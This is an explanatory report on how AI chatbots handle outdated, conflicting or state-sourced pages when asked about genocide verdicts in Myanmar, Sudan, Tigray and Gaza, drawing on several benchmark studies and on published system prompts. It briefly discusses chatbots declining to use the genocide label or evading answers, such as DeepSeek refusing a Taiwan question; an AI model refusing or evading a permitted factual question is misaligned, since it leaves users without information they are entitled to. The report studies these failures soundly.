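| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

One outdated passage at least tripled every model's share of wrong answers, even with the current answer still there to read. This happened although the researchers had given the models the current date, labelled each passage with the date of its last change and told the models to prioritise the most recent information.

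Putting the newest passage first helped some models and hurt others. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88% of the questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 41% correctly with the newest first and 64% with the oldest first. A developer would therefore have to test the order on its own model.

Models were correct far more often when they could tell which passage was current. Llama 3.1 70B was correct 93% of the time when it recognised the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated, but only 25% of the time when it recognised neither. This is a correlation, and easier questions may explain part of it.

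An outdated page can also be worse than no page. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated information, but more often answered that they did not know when it found neither the current nor the outdated answer. In the illustration, a chatbot that retrieved only the CNN article might answer that the case was still awaiting a full hearing, while one that retrieved nothing useful might at least mention its knowledge cutoff.

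These were fairly small open-weight models from 2024, and the largest handled outdated passages best. Current models are much more capable, so their error rates are probably lower, but *HoH* cannot show by how much.

### Stored knowledge against retrieved text

In the last step, a page may contradict what the model learned in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this conflict with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each model to answer without any document. Then they gave it a document containing either the correct answer or an altered one, for example with a number multiplied by 1.5.

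The first column of results below covers cases where the model's stored answer was right and the document was wrong. The other two columns cover the reverse.

| Model | Accepted the wrong document | Kept its wrong stored answer | Accepted the right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% | 79% |
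| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% | 84% |

The models rarely kept a wrong answer when a document gave them the right one, so a model that reads a clear report of the ICJ's ruling should usually accept it. The same tendency is a risk when the document is out of date. A model trained in 2027 might know about the ruling but, after retrieving CNN's 2022 article, tell the user that the case is still going on. The risk may be smaller than the first column suggests, because the CNN article shows its date, while Wu and colleagues' altered documents contained no such clue.

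In the illustration, the old CNN article is a problem for another reason. It matches the model's stored information that the court has not yet decided, so no conflict prompts the model to search further.

Models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had less confidence in their stored answer, and less likely to adopt it when it was far from the correct one. For example, GPT-4o's stored answer for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 milligrams, while the correct figure was 30. It adopted the document's answer when the document gave 30 or 45, but kept its own when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

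A model might assign the ICJ's ruling a low probability because it was the first of its kind. *ClashEval* does not test whether this would lead a model to reject a report of the ruling, since its questions are about numbers, names and places rather than disputed legal conclusions. It also mostly used one document at a time. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the models accepted wrong documents less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

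### Outdated answers in the BBC and EBU study

*ClashEval* tested models from 2024 on documents that researchers had chosen. The EBU and BBC tested finished products. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, but the four assistants were about equally accurate.

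The EBU and BBC describe outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. The 20% also covers invented quotations and other mistakes, so outdated information accounts for only part of it. Several of the examples look like failures at particular steps:

- **Ranking:** Copilot told a BBC tester that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Its source was a BBC article from 2006.
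- **Reading:** Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.
- **Reconciling:** Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

The steps are inferred from the answers, since the testers could not see inside the systems. The Copilot answer about the pope is the most relevant to genocide verdicts. The model reported the new fact but did not change the statement that depended on it. A chatbot could similarly write that the ICJ "is considering" whether Myanmar committed genocide and mention further down that the court delivered its judgment on 19 November.

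Other mistakes concerned political changes only weeks old. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results instead of those from the previous month's election. These events had received heavy coverage, so many current pages must have been available.

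The assistants also did badly when a figure had changed repeatedly. Asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, they gave answers with significant problems 47% of the time, not counting problems with sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. They could easily make the same mistake when asked how many people were killed in El Fasher.

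Each broadcaster began its questions with a request to use its own material where possible, which may have made some answers worse by leading the assistants to search too narrowly. When Yle asked who the pope was, for example, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle.

The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, so it could measure six months of change in its own part of the study. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

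The EBU and BBC do not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July, still gave the October 2025 figures.

### Newer tests by Full Fact

The nearest thing to a follow-up is a benchmark that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact presented in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Full Fact put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established misinformation.

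The chatbots still gave some outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In some answers, Gemini and Claude presented the old rate as current.

Some answers also changed from day to day. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but gave an outdated answer, 2022, on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years.

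Search alone did not prevent mistakes. When asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini found very recent figures but miscalculated. It took the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August itself.

A separate Full Fact trial comes closer to a before-and-after test. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing the new fact check, while others were still wrong.

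A clear, reliable page on the exact claim had gone online between the two questions, but the facts had not changed. The page corrected some answers but not others, and the first reports of a new genocide verdict may well have the same mixed effect.

### Why debunking a falsehood is different

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The American public radio network and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. They wrote 30 questions, a neutral one ("Did this happen?") and a leading one ("Why did this happen?") for each narrative.

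NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in English in mid-July, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six said the premise was false.

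NPR also compared the chatbots with traditional search results and with the AI summaries that appear above them. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient, because one good link is enough to pass even if the user never opens it. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but less often than chatbots did, and they left falsehoods unchallenged more often than search engines did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google disagreed with the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links and that people don't typically ask such questions.

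NewsGuard's 2025 audit used different claims and scoring, so this apparently better result does not show how much chatbots have improved since. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot answers containing false information in NewsGuard's audit had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. Over that year, chatbots had added web search and stopped declining questions about the news.

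Chatbots that are good at debunking false narratives may still be worse at updating a verdict. An assistant can often reject a false narrative by checking who is behind it and whether reliable outlets confirm it. Those checks can miss a verdict that was once correct but has since been superseded. CNN's 2022 article on the Myanmar case, for example, is accurate and comes from a well-known news organisation. To see that it is out of date, the assistant has to notice when it was published and look for anything that happened later.

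Fact checks also make debunking easier because they repeat the false claim and explain why it is wrong, so a search for the claim tends to find them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that models begin to cite new debunks and reliable reporting as they appear online. News reports of a judgment, however, seldom mention that older articles calling the case undecided are now out of date.

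Suspicion of surprising claims helps an assistant reject an invented story about a monastery, but it may also have contributed to the denials about Maduro and the stranded astronauts.

NPR's scoring of search results was not designed to catch outdated information either. It counted a link as irrelevant if the page was older than the event and gave no broader context. That makes sense in a test for propaganda, because an old page cannot repeat a newly invented story, but in a test of genocide verdicts those older pages would be the most likely to produce a wrong answer.

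## Which sources do chatbots pick, and how does the choice change the answer?

Chatbots draw on news reports, official documents, Wikipedia, company websites and government-controlled media, in proportions that vary by chatbot. On genocide, the choice of page often determines how strong the verdict sounds. After the UN mission for Sudan published its report on El Fasher in February 2026, some headlines referred to "hallmarks of genocide" and others stated that the RSF had "committed genocide". All of these pages were current, so a chatbot that avoids old pages could still give either answer.

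When chatbots get recent news wrong, they have usually failed to find the right page. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC stories in six languages, over two weeks in February 2026. The best model answered 95.6% correctly. In more than 70% of the errors, the model had found the wrong source or missed the relevant one. Models that found a correct source almost always gave the correct answer.

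The models also relied on different sources for the same events, so a user's choice of chatbot affects which outlets their news comes from. Suzgun and colleagues point out that developers with more permissive agreements to crawl the BBC's site have an advantage on questions drawn from BBC articles.

The BBC questions each had one exact answer, such as a number or a place. Questions about genocide are harder because different bodies have worded their conclusions differently, so a model can read an accurate page correctly and still give the user the wrong impression.

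### State-controlled media in the Forum AI study

Forum AI, a company that assesses chatbots, published a study of their sources, *Introducing NewsBench*, in May 2026. The company gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer matters, and assessed 12,542 answers. About 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet.

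| Chatbot | Foreign policy answers citing state-controlled media | Answers on all topics with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 51% | About 9% |
| Grok | 44% | 43% |
| Gemini | No separate figure | 25% |
| Claude | No separate figure | 41% |
| All four | 35% | About 30% |

If each chatbot answered the same number of foreign policy questions, Claude and Gemini must have averaged somewhere between 20% and 25%.

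ChatGPT cited state-controlled media most often but made the fewest factual errors. Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained an error. A respectable list of sources clearly doesn't guarantee accuracy, though the columns cover different topics and longer answers have more room for error. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* quotes a statement from Forum AI warning that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors.

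Chinese outlets such as Xinhua, CGTN and Global Times appeared frequently, as did Russian ones. ChatGPT cited Global Times, a state-run tabloid, on the Uighur genocide, which is the example closest to this report's subject. The US government determined in January 2021 that China was committing genocide against the Uighurs, which China denies. Forum AI does not explain what ChatGPT took from the tabloid. It would be reasonable to cite it for China's denial, but not to repeat its description of life in Xinjiang as fact. The 35% figure includes both kinds of citation.

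Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Former officials, economists, journalists and other experts helped set the standards, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. It is easier to tell whether an outlet is state-controlled than whether an answer is neutral, so the citation figures are probably more reliable than the study's findings on political bias.

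The chatbots' developers do not seem to have checked the results. Anthropic told Bloomberg, whose article The Straits Times carried, that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. The other three companies did not comment. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, argues that outside companies should do this kind of assessment. Forum AI is one of those companies, so she has an interest in showing that the need is great.

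Search engines may have much the same problem. In the propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard, AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as traditional search results linked to them, so the ranking of pages may explain many of these citations. But search results show each outlet's name next to its link, while a chatbot may combine claims from several outlets into a single text.

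### What makes a page persuasive to a model

When retrieved pages disagree, the model has to favour one or report the disagreement. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes an early experiment on this, using real web pages about contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then recorded which answer the model gave. They repeated this with other opposing passages, showing each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate was the share of its comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it.

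The researchers then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially. With every model except GPT-4, passages that resembled the question more closely also tended to win more often.

Wan and colleagues tested models that are now old. They also left out the pages' web addresses and publication dates, so the models could not have favoured a UN document over a blog because of its publisher. The result still suggests a risk for genocide verdicts. If a user asks, "Did the RSF commit genocide?", a headline that says the RSF committed genocide matches the question more closely than a UN report about "indicators of a genocidal path". A system that favours close matches would choose the bluntest restatement of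 a finding over the original document.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the missing information about sources. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, building or event, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. The measure was

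source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

where P is the probability that the model gave to answer A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If naming a government agency as the source for A and a newspaper as the source for B raises this to 65%, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

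Overall, the models favoured government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Ranking government agencies first is sensible for a date of birth, which a civil registry records, but it is a poor rule for genocide, where the government may be the accused. The agencies in the experiment were fictional and had no stake in the answer.

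Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government agency's table once, all the models favoured the repeated version. The average shift was about 30 percentage points, although the second copy contained no new evidence. Naming two social media users above a single table produced a shift of only about 6 points, so the models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported it.

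Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better on one small model, cutting the effect by up to 79%.

Many websites carry the same news agency stories about genocide. If the agency's wording is careful, the copies help to spread it. But if one outlet overstates a finding and others copy its article, a model's sources may include several pages that support the overstatement, all based on one writer's choice of words.

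Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably show which source its answers will favor. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was the opposite of the one in their answers. They also cite Dai and colleagues (2025), who found that political bias strongly influenced which news articles models cited. The experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* used only English and did not let the models search or reason step by step, so current chatbots may behave differently.

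### One UN report and its many versions

A chatbot's answer can depend on which page, or even which paragraph, it retrieves. The UN mission's own report on El Fasher, the UN Human Rights Council's *Sudan* (2026), uses several phrases of different strength. The table gives the answer that each phrase would support if a system retrieved nothing else.

| Part of the report | Wording | Answer it would support alone |
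|---|---|---|
| Opening of the summary | "indicators of a genocidal path" | The RSF may be moving towards genocide |
| Start of the legal analysis | "may indicate a path to genocide", when the necessary intent is found | Genocide is possible, but intent is still an open question |
| Finding on the acts | At least three material crimes of genocide are "overwhelmingly present" | The RSF committed acts listed in the Genocide Convention |
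| Finding on intent | The only reasonable inference is that the RSF "acted with genocidal intent" | The mission found genocidal intent |
| Conclusions | "indications pointing to genocide" | The evidence points to genocide |

The second and fourth of these passages are less than two pages apart. Many retrieval systems split long documents into short passages and give the model only the ones that best match the query. A chatbot could therefore cite the UN's report for the claim that the mission had not established intent, even though the report says the opposite four paragraphs later.

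Other organisations and news outlets then restated the report. Committee for Justice's *UN Fact-Finding Mission* used some of the mildest phrases. The word "hallmarks" comes from the report's title and also appears in the news agency AP's *UN experts say destruction by Sudan's rebels in el-Fasher in October* (2026), Burke's *'Hallmark of genocide' found in Sudan's el-Fasher* (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, Mishra's *Sudan* (2026) for UN News, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026).

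The legal news site JURIST used stronger wording in *UN finds evidence of acts of genocide committed by RSF against civilians*, as did allAfrica in the headline of *Sudan* (2026). The strongest wording was in Sudan Tribune's *UN says RSF committed genocide in El-Fasher takeover* (2026) and Diarra's *Sudan’s RSF Militia Committed Genocide, UN Probe Finds* (2026), written for The Rio Times.

Suppose a user asks, "Has the UN found that the RSF committed genocide in El Fasher?" The hypothetical answers below show what each wording would support on its own.

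| Page | Wording | Answer it would support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Justice | "ongoing trajectory toward genocide" | No, but UN investigators warned that it was heading that way |
| AP | "hallmarks of genocide", according to "U.N.-backed human rights experts" | Experts backed by the UN found signs of genocide |
| Burke | "hallmarks of genocide", attributed to the UN in the headline | The UN found signs of genocide |
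| Human Rights Watch | Hallmarks of "at least three underlying acts of genocide" | The mission found signs of genocidal acts |
| Mishra | "Hallmarks", three acts, and intent as the only reasonable inference | The mission found the acts and the intent, but called them "hallmarks of genocide" |
| JURIST | "evidence of acts of genocide" | Yes, or at least there is evidence of it |
| allAfrica | "Genocidal Campaign Waged" in the headline, "pointing to genocide" in the text | Yes from the headline, probably from the text |
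| Sudan Tribune | "committed genocide" in the headline, "core criteria of genocide" in the text | Yes |
| Diarra | "Committed Genocide" | Yes |

Mishra's article gives the most complete account because it includes the acts, the intent and the mission's cautious label. The phrase "acts of genocide" can refer to the acts listed in the Convention without the intent, but a reader who sees it in a headline may think the question of intent is settled. Human Rights Watch understates the finding on the acts when it refers to their "hallmarks", because the mission was far more definite about the acts than about the overall label.

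The Sudan Tribune headline is defensible as a legal conclusion, because the mission found every element of the crime, but it is inaccurate as a report of what the mission said. A chatbot that writes "the UN says" and cites the article would attribute to the investigators a sentence they chose not to write.

The pages also differ on when the report came out. Sudan Tribune and Committee for Justice give Tuesday 17 February, while AP and Mishra give Thursday 19 February. The formal UN document is dated 10 March. A chatbot that treated these as separate reports would count the same finding three times.

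Diarra's article of 24 July could cause a bigger problem. A system that compares dates would find "hallmarks of genocide" in February and "committed genocide" in July, and might answer that the UN had strengthened its finding. The mission did publish a second report in July, but as additional evidence for its earlier finding. On the day of that report, Arab News' *UN launches urgent inquiry into Sudan’s El-Obeid* (2026) still used "hallmarks of genocide".

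The opening of the Arab News article attributes the atrocities that bear markers of genocide to "the warring parties", although the headline names only the RSF. A chatbot that relied on this opening could tell the user that the UN also suspects the Sudanese army of genocide. The mission inferred genocidal intent only on the part of the RSF.

Headlines can also lead people to ask chatbots questions with false premises. Someone who has read that the RSF "committed genocide" may ask, "When did the UN rule on the genocide in El Fasher?", but the UN mission cannot issue rulings. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on news questions containing subtle false premises. Models that answered 88–96% of ordinary questions correctly got only 19–70% of these right, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented facts 64% of the time.

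### Interested parties as sources

Governments and armed groups accused of genocide publish their own accounts, and so do their opponents. A party's statement is the best source for its position, but is not enough to establish whether that position is correct.

| Party | What its statements can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The RSF and the government aligned with it | Whether they accept the UN findings | Whether the RSF committed genocide |
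| Sudan's army-led government | What it accuses the RSF and the United Arab Emirates of | Whether that accusation is true |
| Myanmar's government | Whether it accepts the ICJ's ruling | Whether the court found genocide, or whether the ruling is binding |

The government aligned with the RSF rejects the UN findings. An answer about the dispute should report this denial and attribute it to that government. If a chatbot relied on the denial to say that "claims of genocide in El Fasher are unproven", it would be presenting the accused side's position as its own conclusion.

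Sudan's army-led government is the harder case because its position agrees with much of the independent evidence. It accused the Emirates at the ICJ of complicity in genocide, but it is at war with the RSF and has an obvious reason to make the accusation. If a chatbot writes that the United States, UN investigators and Sudan's government all support the claim of genocide, it seems to be listing three independent assessments, even though Sudan's government is a party to the war.

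According to the UN Human Rights Council, Sudan's government did not respond to the UN mission's request for a visit in November 2025 or to its draft report in February 2026. The RSF did not answer the mission's letter and list of questions in December, although it had said publicly that it would cooperate.

Statements by an accused party can still be evidence of facts, particularly when they go against its interests. After the RSF took El Fasher, its leader, Hemedti, praised his fighters as "lions and heroes" but acknowledged that "some violations occurred", and that admission is more useful evidence than the praise.

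Myanmar's government has rejected the ICJ's judgment. An answer about whether Myanmar will comply must mention this, but the rejection doesn't change what the court decided. A model that generally favours government sources, as the models in *Whose Facts Win?* did, could give the rejection too much weight, especially if many websites repeat it.

### Wikipedia and the dispute over Gaza

Wikipedia affects chatbot answers because developers train models on it and search tools retrieve it. Its editors can add a new verdict within hours, which makes it useful on this subject. An article's opening sentence matters most, since the model may receive only a short passage from the top.

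In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected to the opening of the English Wikipedia article "Gaza genocide". He wrote on the article's discussion page that it presented a contested claim, that Israel was committing genocide, in Wikipedia's own voice. Other editors defended the wording as a fair summary of the scholarly and expert sources. Administrators had temporarily restricted editing of the article.

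By then, a UN commission of inquiry had found genocide, Israel had rejected the finding, and the ICJ had not ruled. The critics wanted the opening to say who had reached the conclusion, while its defenders thought experts agreed strongly enough to state it directly. Wikipedia's readers can scroll down to see who disagrees, but a chatbot's user may get only the first sentence, with a citation to Wikipedia that does not identify the commission, the scholars or the court.

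If editors change the opening, a chatbot that relies on it may change its answer the same day, even though no court or government has changed its position. Someone comparing the two answers could easily mistake the edit for a new determination.

### The language of the question

English Wikipedia can influence the answers chatbots give to people who write in other languages. Suzgun and colleagues found that the models answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. They wrote fluent Hindi, but the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi news stories used to write the questions.

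Arabic was among the languages with scores of 89–91%, which is fairly good news for users in Sudan. These scores probably overstate everyday performance because search engines find BBC stories easily and the questions were multiple-choice. In a one-day comparison, accuracy was about 16–17% lower on average when the models had to answer without options. The study did not include Burmese, Amharic or Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray.

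The language of a question can also lead a chatbot to state media. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

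Even without search, answers can differ by language because state media are part of the training data. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which people compared answers to political questions about China asked in Chinese and in English. More than 75% of the time, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government. Hendrix's *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026) reports that the researchers traced text scripted by China's Publicity Department in open training datasets and found that commercial models had memorised phrases typical of state media.

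The same study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Models tended to describe governments with tighter media control more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. Burmese is spoken mostly in Myanmar, where the authorities tightly restrict the press, so answers in Burmese about the ICJ's ruling need extra checking. Arabic is different because people speak it in many countries, and no single government controls most of what they publish.

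### Thin coverage of Sudan and Tigray

No published study seems to have tested whether thin coverage of Sudan or Tigray makes chatbot answers worse. There is good reason to expect that it does, because so many errors begin when a chatbot fails to find the right page. The UN Human Rights Council reports that internet connections in El Fasher were cut during the takeover. Starlink, a satellite internet service, was the only link left to the outside world, and the RSF controlled and monitored access to it. Residents could not freely publish what they saw, and much of the later evidence came from survivors who had reached Chad or South Sudan.

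Chatbots may also affect how much reporting exists in future. FDD (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that citations bring news outlets readers and income, so outlets that AI tools don't cite may struggle to survive. The foundation campaigns against foreign state media, and its memo is advocacy. But if the memo is right about income, small outlets that cover wars such as Sudan's are poorly placed to absorb the loss.

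When few pages cover a topic, each one has more influence on the answer. The title of the New Lines Institute's report, *Genocide in Tigray*, closely matches what a user is likely to type. The UN commission and the US government used other labels, so their pages match a question about genocide less well. A chatbot that selects pages by their similarity to the question could therefore answer mainly from the think tank's report and omit the official findings.

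## How should a model answer when the verdict may have changed?

When a user asks whether a campaign of violence is genocide, a model can follow one of four broad policies:

- repeat the verdict of the most authoritative body
- list every verdict, with the body and the date
- apply the legal definition to the facts and reach its own conclusion
- describe the events but decline to use the label "genocide"

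Nobody seems to have tested these policies against each other, so the case for each rests on argument and on the dates and wording of real verdicts.

### The case for and against each policy

A model that repeats the most authoritative verdict doesn't have to judge the evidence itself, and a reader can check its answer against one document. The British government takes a strict form of this position by leaving genocide determinations to courts. The main weakness is delay, because the most authoritative bodies are also the slowest. The ICJ took seven years to decide the Myanmar case. During that time, many people could have taken the true statement that the court had not found genocide to mean that the claim was weak.

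Listing every verdict shows the reader who decided what, and a dated entry stays true after a newer verdict appears. Jimmy Wales and other critics of Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article similarly asked for its opening to identify who had reached the conclusion. But a plain list gives a think tank's report the same weight as a court's judgment, and it leaves a user who asked a simple question to work out the answer.

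The best argument for applying the definition directly is that a state's duty to prevent genocide can begin years before any verdict, so someone has to assess the evidence early. The New Lines Institute made such an assessment for Tigray.

A chatbot is poorly equipped to do the same. The International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar has 49 paragraphs on how much weight the evidence deserves and another 151 on the facts before the judges turn to the law. A chatbot cannot question witnesses, and it often works from a few retrieved passages. In *Poli-Bias*, models also analysed identical acts differently when the attacker and victim swapped places, so a model's conclusion could depend partly on which countries are involved.

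A model that declines to use the label avoids accusing or clearing anyone without a court's authority, and it cannot give an outdated verdict. No developer seems to defend this as a general rule, although DeepSeek's website did something similar when it refused to answer whether Taiwan belongs to China. But a verdict is a fact that users may need. An account of Srebrenica that never uses the word "genocide" leaves out what the ICJ decided in 2007, and reads much like the versions that deniers prefer.

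### Testing the policies on real dates

The table assumes that the model has every verdict published by the date shown.

| Case and date | Most authoritative verdict | All verdicts, dated | Definition applied to the facts | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 15 December 2024 | War crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, according to the US. Accurate, but easy to misread as "not genocide" | The same US conclusion, dated a year earlier. Accurate, but no direct answer | Perhaps genocide, depending on how the model reads intent | Evasive |
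| Myanmar, 18 November 2026 | Either "genocide, according to the US" or "no ruling yet" | Accurate: UN mission 2018, US 2022, ICJ pending | Could go either way | Evasive: leaves out the US determination |
| Myanmar, 20 November 2026 | Genocide, according to the ICJ. Accurate | Accurate, if the ruling does not get lost in the list | Could contradict a binding ruling | Misleading: leaves out the ruling |
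| Tigray, December 2026 | War crimes and crimes against humanity. Accurate, but easy to misread as "not genocide" | Accurate, but the newest entry has the least authority | Depends on the standard of proof | Close to the official position, but leaves out the argument for genocide |

In December 2024, a model could truthfully report that the United States had found ethnic cleansing and other crimes in Sudan a year earlier. It would have been false to report that the United States had decided the violence was not genocide, and a short answer can easily confuse the two. The statement "The US has not determined that genocide occurred" was true then but became false on 7 January 2025, so it also needs a date.

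A model that applied the definition of genocide could have called the attacks on the Masalit in Sudan genocide before the US government did. Blinken had described those attacks in December 2023, so much of the relevant evidence was already public. But no court has ruled on the current war, so a researcher still could not reliably mark the model's answer right or wrong.

The day before the Myanmar ruling, the United States had made a genocide determination but the ICJ, the more authoritative body, had not yet decided. A policy of repeating the most authoritative verdict therefore needs a rule for pending cases. The simplest rule is to give both facts in one sentence: "The United States determined in 2022 that Myanmar's military had committed genocide, and the ICJ is still considering the question."

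Two days later, a model that assessed the evidence itself might reasonably have agreed with the six dissenting judges. But if it answered only "No, Myanmar did not commit genocide," the user would not learn that the court had just decided the opposite.

For Tigray, a list in date order ends with the New Lines Institute's report of June 2024. A reader could easily conclude that the official label had changed from crimes against humanity to genocide, as it had for Sudan. Putting the UN commission and the US government before the think tank avoids this. A model that applied the definition of genocide would first have to choose a standard of proof, and the New Lines Institute's was much lower than the ICJ's.

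The results change if the model has no search and its knowledge ends in June 2026. If asked about Myanmar on 20 November, a model that repeats the highest verdict would wrongly say that the ICJ has not ruled. A dated list would still be true, because the judges were deliberating in June. A model that applies the definition would lose little accuracy, because its evidence about 2017 is the same. It might even reach the court's conclusion, but the user would not learn that the court had ruled.

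Combining the policies is probably best. A model should open with the most authoritative verdict on the exact question, naming the body and the date, and mention any higher body still considering the case. It can then add other important verdicts in order of weight. It can use the legal definition to explain what remains in dispute, such as intent, but should not present its own application of the definition as a verdict.

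### What developers' published rules require

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of the documentation with the prompt in English, includes the version of 9 November 2026. It gives the end of May 2026 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and instructs Claude to:

- give its latest information on current events, note that it may be outdated and point to web search
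- neither confirm nor deny later claims that it cannot verify without search
- say so wherever its knowledge "could be superseded"
- mention the cutoff only when relevant

If a user with search switched off tells Claude that the ICJ has just found Myanmar responsible for genocide, under these rules Claude should say that it cannot confirm this. A flat denial, like ChatGPT's answer about Nicolás Maduro, would break the rules.

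The 1 September 2026 version in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has similar rules and a cutoff at the end of June. It also tells Claude to say it doesn't know when it has no real basis for a fact. A model following this instruction would not guess the outcome of a pending case, even if the guess might be right.

The rules are harder to apply when the user doesn't mention any news. "Did Myanmar commit genocide?" sounds like a question about history, and Claude has to recognise that the legal answer could have changed. Almost any verdict could be superseded, but some are much more likely to be. If the chance of a new verdict is q each month, the chance of at least one in m months is

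1 − (1 − q)^m

If the chance of the verdict on Tigray changing were 3% a month (an invented figure), the chance of a change over six months would be about 17%. If judges are already deliberating on a case, the monthly chance might be 15%, which gives about 62% over six months. The published rules do not set a threshold for mentioning the date, but a sensible reading is that Claude should always mention it when a case is pending.

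Anthropic also tells Claude to be cautious about sharing opinions on "currently contested political topics" and to give a fair overview of existing positions instead. This favours listing existing verdicts over reaching a new one, but the rule does not specify whether genocide in Sudan is a contested political topic, a legal question or both. The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to state settled facts plainly and add no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". That instruction appears in a paragraph about politicians and parties, so it is unclear whether Anthropic means it to cover a court judgment with six dissents.

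Claude may also decline to give a one-word answer on a complex or contested issue, which is reasonable if someone asks whether genocide occurred in Tigray. But if someone asks whether the US government has determined that it did, the answer is "no", and declining to give it would be evasive.

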